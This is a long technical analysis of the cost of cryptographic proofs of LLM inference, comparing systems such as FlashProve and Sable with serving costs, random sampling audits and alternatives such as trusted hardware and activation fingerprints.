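FlashProve's baseline can be used to estimate roughly how much longer proving takes than serving on a fast engine. If an engine served Qwen3-30B-A3B as efficiently per active parameter as vLLM served Maverick, it would process 4,096 input tokens in about a tenth of a second, and the 84.7-second proof would take 800 to 1,100 times as long. The factor would probably be lower in practice because attention is a larger share of the work in such a small model, but it would still be many times higher than 17.

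*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) cites zkLLM in describing proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Comparing zkLLM with a fast baseline, SGLang running Qwen2.5-32B, supports that description.

Per parameter and token, zkLLM took about 8,700 times as long as SGLang's prefill. zkLLM ran on an older GPU, so the ratio on the same chip would be lower, but very likely still in the thousands.

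### Faster chips and reused context

Serving costs are falling quickly. Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the much newer GB300 chip has about 25 times the H100's capacity for serving AI agents, but only 2.5 times its speed at 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA claims that GB300 systems have up to 35 times lower cost per token than the H100's generation on work that needs fast replies. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the next generation increases output per watt more than tenfold again.

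However, multiplying FlashProve's factor of 72 by 25 would be a mistake. Most of the gain on the GB300 comes from memory, connections between chips and serving software, which benefit decode most. Prefill depends more on arithmetic, so its gain is probably closer to 2.5-fold. New chips therefore make reply tokens cheaper relative to prompt tokens, and the overhead factor for a service that writes long replies moves towards prefill's higher factor.

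Maverick's record speed supports this. insideHPC's *AI Inference* (2025) reports that a server with eight B200 chips running Maverick reached 72,000 tokens per second, or 9,000 per chip. If those are reply tokens, each B200 generated text about as fast as an H100 processed prompts in FlashProve's comparison. FlashProve's speed on one H100 is about 81 times lower than the B200's speed. The gap in dollars is smaller, because a B200 costs more per hour than an H100.

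Provers would also run faster on newer chips, but the gain would probably be smaller. They mostly do ordinary integer arithmetic, and the circuits for that have improved less than the circuits for matrix products. Better proving software could make up some of the difference.

Providers can also save money by keeping the intermediate values of a conversation and reusing them when the user sends the next message. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by two infrastructure companies, WEKA and Nebius, on an eight-GPU server that ran 512 coding-agent sessions at once for eight hours. The server produced 3.7 times as many reply tokens per GPU-hour when it could keep these values in shared storage. Without that storage, 60% of its prefill work was reprocessing text it had already processed.

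A proof of each new reply has to cover the whole conversation again. A provider could avoid this repetition by proving the finished conversation once, but the customer would get no proof until the end. For agents that make many calls with a growing context, proving each call separately would cost much more relative to serving than the published factors suggest.

### Cost per reply token

Proving the worked request costs 7.2 cents, or $15.70 per million tokens covered. If we count only the 512 reply tokens, the cost is $141 per million, nine times as much.

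Long prompts widen the gap. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a general request has 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 reply tokens, while requests from agents have 25,000 or 128,000 prompt tokens for the same length of reply. At a constant $15.70 per million tokens covered, the cost of a proof per million reply tokens would be:

| Prompt tokens per reply token | Tokens covered per reply token | Proving cost per million reply tokens |
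|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | $141 |
| 25 | 26 | $408 |
| 128 | 129 | $2,025 |

The last two figures are probably too low, because attention takes more work per token in longer texts. They are also hypothetical, since those requests are longer than any that Sable has proved.

FlashProve's default policy is an extreme case. Proving a full 1,024-token window costs only 0.64 cents when the prover works in batches of 24, but each proof checks a single token, so a million checked tokens would cost about $6,400.

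In a full batch with 8-bit SGLang, serving the worked request costs $0.21 per million tokens covered, or $1.90 per million reply tokens. Proving costs 74 times as much by either count. Dividing the $141 proving cost per million reply tokens by the $0.21 serving cost per million tokens covered would give a meaningless factor of about 670, because the two figures count different tokens.

### Comparison with list prices

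It is even easier to make mistakes when comparing a proof with a list price, because providers charge different rates for prompts and replies. At Luna's rates, the worked request would cost a customer 0.14 cents. If a proof cost the same as one for Qwen2.5-32B, it would cost 50 times as much as the request. Dividing the proof cost of $15.70 per million covered tokens by Luna's $1.20 per million reply tokens would instead give 13, and dividing the proof cost of $141 per million reply tokens by $1.20 would give 118.

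The factor of 50 is lower than the 74 for GPU cost because a list price usually includes more than GPU time. It also has to pay for training, staff, idle chips and profit. The two ratios are related by a simple formula:

proving cost ÷ list price = overhead factor × (GPU cost of serving ÷ list price)

If a provider spends 5% of its list price on GPU time for serving, an overhead factor of 80 means that proving costs four times the list price. If the provider added only that cost to the list price, the customer would pay five times the normal price for a reply with a proof.

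This could make proofs look affordable for expensive models. If a frontier model, one of the most capable available, cost $5 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million reply tokens, the worked request would cost the customer 3.3 cents. A proof at the 7.2 cents calculated for Qwen2.5-32B would cost only about twice as much.

A frontier model may be much larger than Qwen2.5-32B, though. If it used ten times as many parameters per token and proving time grew in proportion, the proof would cost 72 cents, or about 22 times the price of the request. Proving time might grow somewhat more slowly than that, since larger models tend to take less time per parameter.

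The companies that sell frontier models do not publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell which of these ratios is closer to the truth. They also can't work out a model's size from its price, because they don't know how much of the price covers GPU time.

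## What costs does the prover's running time leave out?

The 7 cents it costs to prove a request with Sable covers only the prover's GPU time. The provider also has to serve a slower and slightly less accurate version of the model, and each proof takes up more than 100 megabytes. The customer waits a minute or more for the proof and then spends about 20 seconds checking it. If the weights are secret, the provider can use a commitment only a limited number of times.

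### Accuracy of the integer model

Sable's exact test works only if the provider serves the integer model. Solberg compared Sable's integer models with the 16-bit originals on Wikipedia text, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). "Same first choice" in the table is the share of positions in the Wikipedia text where a version and the original rank the same next token first.

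| Model and version | Perplexity above the original | Same first choice | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Sable | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, Sable | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
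| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen2.5-32B's 1.4-point loss on MMLU means about 200 more wrong answers on the test's 14,042 questions. Ordinary 8-bit serving loses only 0.2 points.

Perplexity is a poor guide to these losses. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the smallest rise in perplexity but the largest loss on MMLU. According to Solberg, this is because the Qwen3 models are less certain of their MMLU answers, so a numerical error of the same size changes more of them.

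Converting a model to an integer version can also change how it behaves. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Results for the original may not apply to the integer version, so an evaluator has to test the integer version itself.

The top-ranked token from Sable's Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original model's at 13.7% of positions, compared with 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve's Maverick. This comparison is rough because the models differ. According to Solberg, the FlashProve team ran no task benchmarks. A provider that uses FlashProve's optional policy can keep serving its floating-point model, so its customers lose no accuracy but get the looser test.

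Most of Sable's loss probably comes from using small integers rather than from integer arithmetic itself. Sable feeds only 8-bit numbers into its matrix products. zkLLM keeps 16 binary digits after the point, and it raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-13B by only about 0.1%.

Solberg made individual steps of the integer Qwen2.5-32B more precise to see which ones mattered. Widening the queries and keys in attention from 8 to 12 bits removed 37% of the perplexity gap. Solberg estimates that this would raise the cost of a 4,096-token proof from 6.4 to 8.4 cents, and of a 16,384-token proof from 28 to 46 cents. Computing softmax more precisely didn't help, and 16-bit softmax outputs would add 15% to proving time at the shorter length and 35% at the longer one. Solberg did not find the source of the other 63% of the gap, but suspects the 8-bit activations that enter every matrix product.

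On the Qwen3 models, Solberg recovered some of the loss by changing how the existing precision is divided between queries and keys, which adds nothing to proving time. This reduced the increase in perplexity over the original from 8.6% to 6.6% for Qwen3-32B, and from 4.1% to 1.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Sable's integer function is also undefined for inputs that push an intermediate value out of its permitted range. An honest provider can't produce a proof for such an input. No such input appeared in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and test prompts, or in 160 sequences of random or repetitive text meant to provoke the failure. Someone who knows the weights could still search for one.

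### Serving speed

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B generates 27.5 tokens per second when a GPU handles one request at a time, slightly more than the 8-bit floating-point version's 25.3. But in a batch of 32 requests, it generates 79% as many tokens per second (429 versus 542) and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Over the whole test, it produces 58% as many reply tokens per second, so a busy provider would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs for the same traffic.

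This accounts for the extra second of GPU time that the provider spends on every request, proved or not. A proof takes roughly 104 seconds, so if the provider proves fewer than about one request in a hundred, the slower integer model adds more GPU time than the proofs do. The provider can't run the integer model only on the requests it will have to prove, because the checks would be worthless if it knew those requests in advance.

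Song proposes FlashProve-Next, which keeps the normal floating-point serving engine and adds code to record intermediate values as it runs. The prover later shows that selected operations are correct to within the rounding error expected of the hardware. In tests on five models, checks of 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows of other operations produced no false alarms. A full proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

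Song also argues that serving one model and proving another can leak information. An honest provider may sometimes fail to produce a proof because its floating-point reply disagrees with the integer model. Each failure depends on values inside the model that should stay secret, so someone who sends enough queries can learn about those values from the pattern of failures.

### Size, checking time and memory

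The hash-based methods that sped up proving also made proofs much larger. zkLLM's proof for a 13-billion-parameter model is 188 kilobytes, while FlashProve's is about 19 megabytes. Sable's proofs range from 111 to 500 megabytes.

| Proof | Tokens covered | Proof size | Time to check on a CPU | Prover's main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | 19 MB | 17 s | 260 GB |
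| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 111 MB | 20 s | 77 GB |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 141 MB | 19 s | 108 GB |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 362 MB | 40 s | 188 GB |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 500 MB | 56 s | 186 GB |

The two systems differ less in size per token covered than in total file size. FlashProve uses about 18 kilobytes per token, while Sable uses 34 for a 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B and 22 for a 16,384-token one.

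More than half of Sable's smallest Qwen2.5-32B proof consists of data for the random checks on its commitments. The prover arranges the weights and intermediate values in about 32,600 columns, and the proof must include four numbers from every column for each of the verifier's 153 checks. At four bytes per number, this data takes up about 80 megabytes.

If data transfer cost 5 cents per gigabyte, sending a FlashProve proof would cost about 0.1 cents and sending the 141-megabyte Sable proof about 0.7 cents. The Sable transfer would cost about a ninth as much as making the proof, but roughly seven times as much as serving a similar request on a busy GPU. Storing 100,000 proofs a day would take 1.9 terabytes a day for FlashProve and 14 for Sable. A provider could instead keep the texts and make proofs on request, as long as it also kept the model and its commitment.

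Checking a proof takes little computing but is slow enough for a customer to notice. Constantin reports that checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary CPU. Sable's verifier takes 19 seconds on one CPU core for the smallest Qwen2.5-32B proof. The part written in a fast compiled language takes only 1.3 of those seconds, and Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier to take a few seconds. Either time is acceptable for someone checking a single reply. An auditor would need about 200 days to check a million FlashProve proofs on one such CPU, though the work could be split across many machines.

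Sable's verifier also needs the model's full input text, including any system prompt (the instructions a provider places before the user's message). Providers that keep their system prompts secret could not offer Sable proofs to their customers. Song's design hides the system prompt.

The prover needs a lot of ordinary memory as well as a GPU. An eight-GPU server running eight separate copies of FlashProve's prover would need about two terabytes of it, unless the copies could share the weights. With Sable, a 16,384-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B also takes up 77 of the GPU's 96 GB of memory, which leaves no room to serve the model at the same time.

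### The delay before a proof is ready

The proof can follow the reply, so a person can read the answer without waiting for the proof. But making a Sable proof takes 104 seconds, downloading it over a 100-megabit connection takes at least another 11, and checking it takes 19 more. The customer therefore waits more than two minutes to learn whether the reply was genuine.

With FlashProve, downloading and checking add only about 19 seconds to the proving time. More GPUs would let a provider make more proofs at once, but would shorten the wait for a single proof only if the prover could split it among them.

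The delay matters more when software acts on a reply. An agent that waited for a Sable proof before each step would need nearly two hours for 50 steps, even if the model replied instantly. If the agent doesn't wait, it may send a message or change a file before anyone finds out that the reply came from the wrong model.

### How Sable's proofs reveal closed weights

If the weights were secret, each Sable proof would reveal a small part of them, because the verifier sees numbers from the encoded weights during the checks.

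The encoding makes this leak serious because anyone who has half of a codeword can calculate the rest. In the earlier codeword 3, 5, 7, 9, for example, any two entries are enough to redraw the line and recover the original numbers.

Sable encodes the weights in columns of up to 8.4 million numbers and doubles their length. The entries form about 4.2 million groups of four, and each proof reveals 153 groups chosen at random. Some groups come up more than once, so after T proofs a collector can expect to hold the following share of a column:

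share = 1 − e<sup>−153T / 4,194,304</sup>

The share reaches one half when T is about 19,000. At 6.4 cents per proof, that many proofs of Qwen2.5-32B cost about $1,200 in GPU time. If a company used Sable with a secret model of that size and charged only for the GPU time, a customer could in effect buy the weights for $1,200. Several customers could also pool their proofs.

### How long a FlashProve commitment lasts

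The figure of roughly 16 million requests per FlashProve commitment assumes batches of 24. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, so a provider that proves each request alone to reduce the delay can prove only 688,127 requests per commitment.

The next table shows how long each limit would last. The Sable column assumes that a provider uses Sable for a closed model, against Solberg's advice, and that one party collects all the proofs.

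| Proofs per day | Sable, until the weights are exposed | FlashProve, one request per batch | FlashProve, 24 requests per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 days | 1.9 years | 45 years |
| 100,000 | 4.6 hours | 6.9 days | 165 days |
| 10 million | 2.7 minutes | 1.7 hours | 1.7 days |

Replacing a FlashProve commitment takes 39 minutes, which would cost about $1.60 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Each proof takes 9.2 seconds of GPU time, so the commitment adds less than 1% to the GPU time spent on proofs once the provider has made about 25,000 of them. That takes 25 days at 1,000 proofs a day and six hours at 100,000. A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of a model pays more, since each version needs its own commitment. For 1,000 versions of Maverick, the commitments would take 27 days of computing.

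The harder problem is trust when a provider publishes a new commitment after an evaluator has tested the model behind the old one. Customers have no direct way to tell whether the new commitment contains the same weights. Outsiders can't recompute it even if they know the weights, because it includes secret random numbers.

The provider could make all the commitments it expects to need when it releases the model, and have the evaluator check them together. At 10 million proofs a day in full batches, six months of service would require about 110 commitments, which would take 71 hours of computing. That is feasible, but the evaluator would need a way to confirm that all 110 contain the same weights, such as access to the weights or a further proof.

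Song's design aims to remove the limit. The prover checks the opened numbers inside the proof, so the verifier never sees them and the commitment can be reused indefinitely. Song has built a prover that works this way, but the mathematical argument that its fastest version reveals nothing is still incomplete.

### Proving that a proof is valid

Solberg's planned second proof, which shows that Sable's verifier accepted the first, would help with size as well as secrecy because the customer would receive only that proof. The prover can repeat this step, called recursion, until the file is small.

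The second proof takes less work if the verifier has less to do. Sable's verifier mostly computes hashes. For one 4,096-token proof, it originally performed 17.8 million basic hash operations. Solberg reduced that to 4.2 million, mainly by packing the data into fewer columns, letting them share Merkle paths, and leaving out hashes that added no security. The same changes shrank the proof from 360 to 135 MiB.

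Solberg has built some of the planned recursion:

| Part | State in the released version |
|---|---|
| Reducing the verifier's work | built |
| Proving the verifier's hash operations | built and tested; about 5.5 s for a 4,096-token proof |
| Proving the verifier's field arithmetic, about 11 million multiplications | not built |
| Recording a run of the verifier and dividing it into pieces of fixed size | not built |
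| Outer layers that hide the weights and shorten the final proof | not built |

The 5.5-second figure is projected from the measured time for a large block of hashes. It is 6% of the main proof's time, which fits Solberg's estimate of about 10% for the whole second proof. Nobody has measured the complete process.

Other work suggests that the missing parts are feasible. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion to a version of the DeepSeek model and obtains constant-size proofs. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) presents a fast prover for large batches of standard hashes, including BLAKE3, which Sable uses. It can also prove Merkle path openings, which account for part of the verifier's hashing.

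Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from the proof company Succinct that adds secrecy, in the form of zero knowledge, to hash-based proofs of Sable's general type. It increases proving time by about 3%, and Anthropic's Claude has formalised VEIL's main theorems in Lean. If that figure held for Sable, secrecy would add little to the cost of proving. Solberg cautions, however, that combining known zero-knowledge methods with a prover that works through the model one layer at a time needs its own security analysis.

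## Could a provider afford to prove every query?

No commercial provider could afford to prove everything it serves with the provers of late 2026. In most published comparisons, the overhead factor of FlashProve and Sable is roughly 50 to 95. At that rate, a provider that keeps 1,000 GPUs busy generating replies would need another 50,000 to 95,000 to prove them. But a proof that costs a few cents can be worth buying for a single reply when a lot of money depends on it.

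### The bill for a whole fleet

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 1,000 serving GPUs cost about $22 million a year, and the GPUs needed to prove their output would cost $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. With Sable, the provider would also need about 1,700 serving GPUs instead of 1,000, because the integer model is slower.

The extra cost of proving every query is proportional to the overhead factor, and a factor of 1 would double the computing bill. The table shows how far the factor would have to fall for proving to add less than that.

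| Extra computing cost | Overhead factor required | Speed-up needed from a factor of 50 | Speed-up needed from a factor of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50 times | 95 times |
| 10% | 0.1 | 500 times | 950 times |
| 1% | 0.01 | 5,000 times | 9,500 times |

The ratio of proving cost to serving cost falls only if proving improves more than serving does. A new GPU that triples the speed of both doesn't change the ratio. Another gain as large as Sable's over zkLLM (40 to 64 times), with no improvement in serving, would bring it to between 0.8 and 2.4.

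The improvements Solberg lists for Sable are much smaller. Better code might make the proof of a 16,384-token text about 1.6 times faster. Models in which most layers attend only a limited distance back, as some already do, would need far fewer attention scores. Attention is about half the work at that length, so this could at most double the speed again.

Special chips might do more, but there is little evidence yet. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty hardware designs for speeding up proofs, and only three reported a test on a machine-learning model. All three tests used convolutional networks, which are mainly for images. The gain is also limited if a chip speeds up only one operation. In zkLLM's run on 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took 36% of the time, so a chip that made openings instant would make the whole prover only about 1.6 times faster.

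Faster cryptography alone could not reduce the overhead to the levels in the last two rows of the table. The prover has to run the model over the finished text at least once to get the intermediate values. For a request with 4,096 prompt tokens and 512 reply tokens, that pass would take about 0.5 seconds even at SGLang's speed. Serving the same request in a full batch takes 1.4 seconds of GPU time, so the pass alone adds 37%. The provider could skip the pass by saving the values during serving, but the new values that Sable commits to for 4,096 tokens would fill about 330 GB. A provider that wants proofs to add 10% or less therefore has to prove fewer queries, or less of each one.

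A provider could also make proofs later, at night on idle GPUs, but this would cover few queries. If its 1,000 GPUs are busy 60% of the time, the idle time equals 400 GPUs running full-time. If proving a query takes 72 times as much GPU time as serving it, proving all the traffic would take 43,200 GPUs. The idle GPUs could therefore prove less than 1% of the queries.

The files would be a problem even if proving were free. At FlashProve's factor of 72, each serving GPU handles about 8,000 tokens per second, so 1,000 of them handle about 7,800 requests of 1,024 tokens every second. The figures that Pogorelec reports for a single proof then give the following totals for the fleet:

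- The proofs would amount to 147 GB per second. At 5 cents per gigabyte, sending them would cost about ten times as much as the serving GPUs.
- Checking one proof takes 21 seconds on a single CPU thread, so checking them all would occupy about 164,000 threads.
- One commitment to the weights would last about 35 minutes, slightly less than the 39 minutes it takes to make the next one.

Customers could avoid the first two costs by leaving most proofs unopened on the provider's disks, but the provider would still have paid to generate those billions of files.

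### When a single proof is worth buying

A customer who can choose which replies to have proved needs to compare only two amounts. A proof is worth buying if

C < p × L

where C is the cost of the proof, p is the probability that the reply came from the wrong model, and L is the average extra loss that such a reply causes. L includes only the extra loss because the right model makes mistakes too. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the resellers' versions of Gemini gave wrong answers to medical exam questions about 47 percentage points more often than the official one.

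Suppose a wrong chat reply wastes 10 cents of the customer's time and the provider substitutes the model in one reply out of 100. With the same 47-point difference, L is 4.7 cents and the expected loss is 0.047 cents per reply. Sable's proof of the 4,608-token request above costs 7.2 cents, about 150 times as much as it would save.

Now suppose a company asks a model whether a contract lets it cancel an order, and a wrong answer would cost $20,000. L is then $9,400. Even if substitution happens only once in 10,000 replies, the expected loss is 94 cents per reply, 13 times the cost of the proof.

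The next table gives the smallest L that justifies a proof. The 0.64 cents is for a 1,024-token FlashProve request in a batch of 24, and the 72 cents is for a hypothetical model that costs ten times as much to prove as Qwen2.5-32B.

| Probability of substitution | Proof at 0.64 cents | Proof at 7.2 cents | Proof at 72 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.64 | $7.20 | $72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $6.40 | $72 | $720 |
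| 1 in 10,000 | $64 | $720 | $7,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $6,400 | $72,000 | $720,000 |

FlashProve works best for one-word verdicts. If the text fits into 1,024 tokens and the answer is a single token, the default policy is to prove exactly that token. A proof delivered within a minute costs 4.1 cents.

The rule holds only if the customer waits for the proof before acting. A customer who cancels the order before checking the proof may have a claim against the provider, but has already lost the $20,000.

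A proof also doesn't reduce the larger risk in the contract example, which is that the right model gives a wrong answer. If it is wrong 16% of the time, as the official Gemini was in the audit, its mistakes cost the company an average of $3,200 per decision, compared with 94 cents from substitution. The company should first pay for a second opinion, from a person or another model. The proof is still worth 7.2 cents after that, but it adds little to the safety of the decision.

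The hardest number to find is p, the rate of substitution, which nobody has published for the large official providers. Among the resellers, 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test. If that share applied to individual replies, a 7.2-cent proof would pay for itself once L exceeded 16 cents. But a reseller without the weights can't make a proof. It could only pass on one from the company that owns the model, and a customer who can buy directly from that company avoids the reseller's risk without paying for a proof.

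### Cheaper ways to check all traffic

Several other methods could cover every reply at a small fraction of the cost of cryptographic proofs. Each requires the customer to trust someone or something that they would not have to trust with a proof.

**Trusted hardware.** Some data-centre GPUs have a protected mode meant to stop the server's owner from reading or altering the software they run. The hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, and the customer checks the signature. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a personal survey of the field, calls this mode on NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips the practical way to deploy trusted hardware. A hash of the serving software does not by itself identify the model's weights, so the company Tinfoil links the signed hash to a commitment to the weights.

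A GPU in protected mode computes the reply in the ordinary way, and Xia and colleagues describe the method as fast. It also works when the weights are secret, which makes it the main alternative to proofs for closed models. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected mode. The provider also keeps the machines in its own building, and if it extracted a signing key, it could sign false statements about what it runs.

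Anyone who has the weights can check a reply by re-execution, which means running the model again. Regenerating the reply takes about as much compute as serving it, so checking every reply this way would take about 1,000 more GPUs, compared with 72,000 for proving them. Having the model read the finished text in one pass instead would take about 370 for requests like the one above.

Two runs of an ordinary floating-point model on the same query can produce different outputs, even when both are carried out honestly, because rounding differences sometimes change a token. Solberg notes that a single different token changes all the later ones.

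Sable suits only open-weight models, which anyone may rerun, and an integer model always gives the same result. An output can therefore be checked by rerunning the model, which weakens the case for Sable's own proofs. Solberg's engine reads about 4,080 tokens in 1.3 seconds. This costs about 0.09 cents, while making the proof costs 6.4 cents and sending it costs about 0.7 cents. Someone who already has the model loaded on a GPU can rerun the text for less than it costs to send the proof. A customer without such a GPU would have to trust a checking service, but could send the same text to several.

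**Activation fingerprints.** TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues' method, checks a reply by re-execution and tolerates rounding differences. While serving the reply, the provider records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. A verifier with the weights runs the finished text through the model in one pass and tests whether its own values are close enough to the recorded ones. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 4 kilobytes for a 512-token reply. Sable's smallest proof of Qwen2.5-32B is about 34,000 times larger.

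In the tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. But a provider might find a substitution that the researchers didn't try and that TOPLOC would miss. For instance, it could write the reply with a cheap model, then run the right model over the finished text to get a correct fingerprint. The verifier would also have to check that the right model was likely to choose those tokens. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, a research group with a competing method, says that statistical fingerprints can be fooled and considers zero-knowledge proofs too expensive for production.

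**Hidden test tokens.** *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, from the company Ritual, builds on a service that already hides the customer's prompt from the provider, for example by encrypting it.

1. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random places in the prompt and sets the attention rules so that they interact only with one another. They have no effect on the real reply.
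2. The provider runs the model on the hidden text without knowing which tokens are the test.
3. The customer compares the scores that the model gives for the next token after each test token with a stored list of correct scores.

For a 100-token prompt, the three extra tokens add 3% to the computation, and a provider has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all their positions. In the experiments, ordinary GPU variation changed the scores by at most 10.9 on the paper's distance measure, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. A provider that skips one random token would still pass 97% of the time, but it would save almost no computation.

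The drawback is the computation needed to hide the prompt. One version of the method ran a single pass of LLaMA-2-7B in about a fifteenth of the time taken by the best cryptographic prover in the comparison. That prover was apparently zkLLM, and FlashProve and Sable have since improved on zkLLM by a larger factor. The private computation also has to run separately for every new token while the customer waits, whereas a proof covers the whole reply in one pass. The weights must be public, and a trusted party has to compute the list of correct scores. The method therefore makes sense mainly for customers who would pay for private prompts anyway.

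| Method | Extra computing, relative to serving | Who needs the weights | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | 50–95 times | provider | the mathematics and the verifier program |
| Trusted hardware | small | provider | the chip's maker and its protected mode |
| Re-execution | about 1, or 0.4 in one pass | provider and verifier | whoever reruns the model |
| TOPLOC | about 0.4, for the verifier's pass | provider and verifier | whoever reruns the model, and that the fingerprint is hard to fake |
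| Hidden test tokens | 3% for a 100-token prompt, plus the much larger cost of private inference | anyone | the privacy method and the stored list |

For open-weight models, rerunning the query provides nearly everything a proof does at about a hundredth of the cost. For closed models, a provider could use trusted hardware, which is cheap, or give an auditor a copy of the weights to rerun replies. A full proof is therefore worth its cost mainly when the verifier isn't allowed to have the weights and won't trust the hardware or a third party. Two rival governments checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement might be in that position, particularly if the chips come from one of their countries.

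A proof can also serve as a lasting record, which a court could use to examine a disputed reply years after the provider had deleted the model.

### The case for proving everything

This reasoning averages the risk over many replies, but an attacker can choose which reply to alter. Anthropic lists attackers who tamper with the stream of tokens as a concern, along with routing services that swap models to save money. One altered reply to a coding agent could plant a security hole in a widely used program. The damage would be unrelated to the price of the query, and nobody could have known beforehand that this query needed a proof. If every reply had to come with a proof, a missing one would immediately signal a problem.

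Proofs are necessary only against a dishonest provider, though, because a provider has cheaper defences against outside attackers. An ordinary digital signature reveals changes made between the server and the customer. To detect an attacker inside the server, the provider can compare replies with what its own model would produce, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose.

Proving every query also doesn't stop the altered reply in time unless the agent waits for each proof. With Sable, those waits would total nearly two hours for 50 steps. A developer could instead buy proofs only for steps that the agent can't undo, such as publishing code, and make it wait only before those. If two of the 50 steps are irreversible, the agent waits less than five minutes in total for two proofs.

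If a reply turns out to matter only later, a provider that has kept its records can prove it on request. A 4,608-token request takes about 18 kilobytes to store, so keeping every text costs very little compared with proving it.

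## What does proving a random sample of queries cost, and what does it catch?

If a provider falsifies 1% of its replies, proving 299 replies chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching it. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof, the 299 proofs cost about $19, whether the service answers a hundred thousand queries a day or a billion. Random sampling is therefore a cheap way to detect widespread cheating, but it is unlikely to catch a provider that falsifies only a few replies.

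### How many proofs detection takes

Call a reply false if the committed model did not produce it, and suppose that a fraction f of all replies are false. A randomly chosen reply is genuine with probability 1 − f, and n independent choices are all genuine with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of choosing at least one false reply is therefore

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

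The provider cannot make a valid proof for a false reply, so choosing one is enough to expose it. For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

proofs, rounded up. When f is small, this is close to 3/f.

| Share of replies that are false | Proofs for 95% detection | GPU cost | Proofs for 99% detection | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1.90 | 44 | $2.80 |
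| 1% | 299 | $19 | 459 | $29 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $192 | 4,603 | $295 |

The formula does not include total traffic, for the same reason that a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. *DiFR* (2025) similarly argues, for checks by re-execution, that a systematic fault in a provider's service will show up in a random sample of outputs, so verifiers don't have to check every output.

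The verifier's own work remains manageable. Checking 299 Sable proofs takes about 95 minutes on one CPU core and requires downloading 42 GB.

A provider that falsifies 0.2% of its replies would pass a test of 299 proofs 55% of the time. A pass also applies only to the period from which the sample came, so the verifier has to keep sampling. Proving 299 replies every day would cost about $7,000 a year. If a provider falsifies 0.1% of its replies, daily testing would have a 26% chance of detecting it on the first day and about a 95% chance within ten days.

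### Audits that see only the text

An auditor without proofs can still send queries and look for signs of another model in the replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) analyses how many queries this takes when a provider uses a substitute model for only a fraction of its traffic. The auditor counts "tells", replies more typical of the substitute than of the real model. Evidence grows with the number of separate queries, not with the length of each reply.

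The real model also produces some tells, which makes substitution harder to detect. Suppose tells appear in 2% of the real model's replies and 50% of the substitute's. If the provider substitutes 1% of replies, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.48%. The auditor needs about 10,000 queries to distinguish those rates with a 5% chance of error in either direction. At a substitution rate of 0.1%, it needs about 930,000. The number of queries grows with 1/f<sup>2</sup>, where f is the substitution rate, whereas the number of proofs grows with 1/f.

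Text-only audits can still cost less money. A query with 100 prompt tokens and 10 reply tokens costs about 0.003 cents at the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, so 930,000 queries would cost about $30, compared with $192 for 2,995 proofs. Their larger weakness is that a provider may recognise the test queries. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that providers can defeat audits that rely on known prompts by serving the right model only for those prompts. With proofs, the verifier can choose which ordinary queries to check after the provider has replied.

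### The cost of a fixed sampling rate

A contract might instead require proofs for a fixed share of queries, called the sampling rate. The added cost is then the serving cost multiplied by the sampling rate and the overhead factor.

| Sampling rate | Added cost at a factor of 50 | Added cost at a factor of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500% | 950% |
| 1% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.95% |

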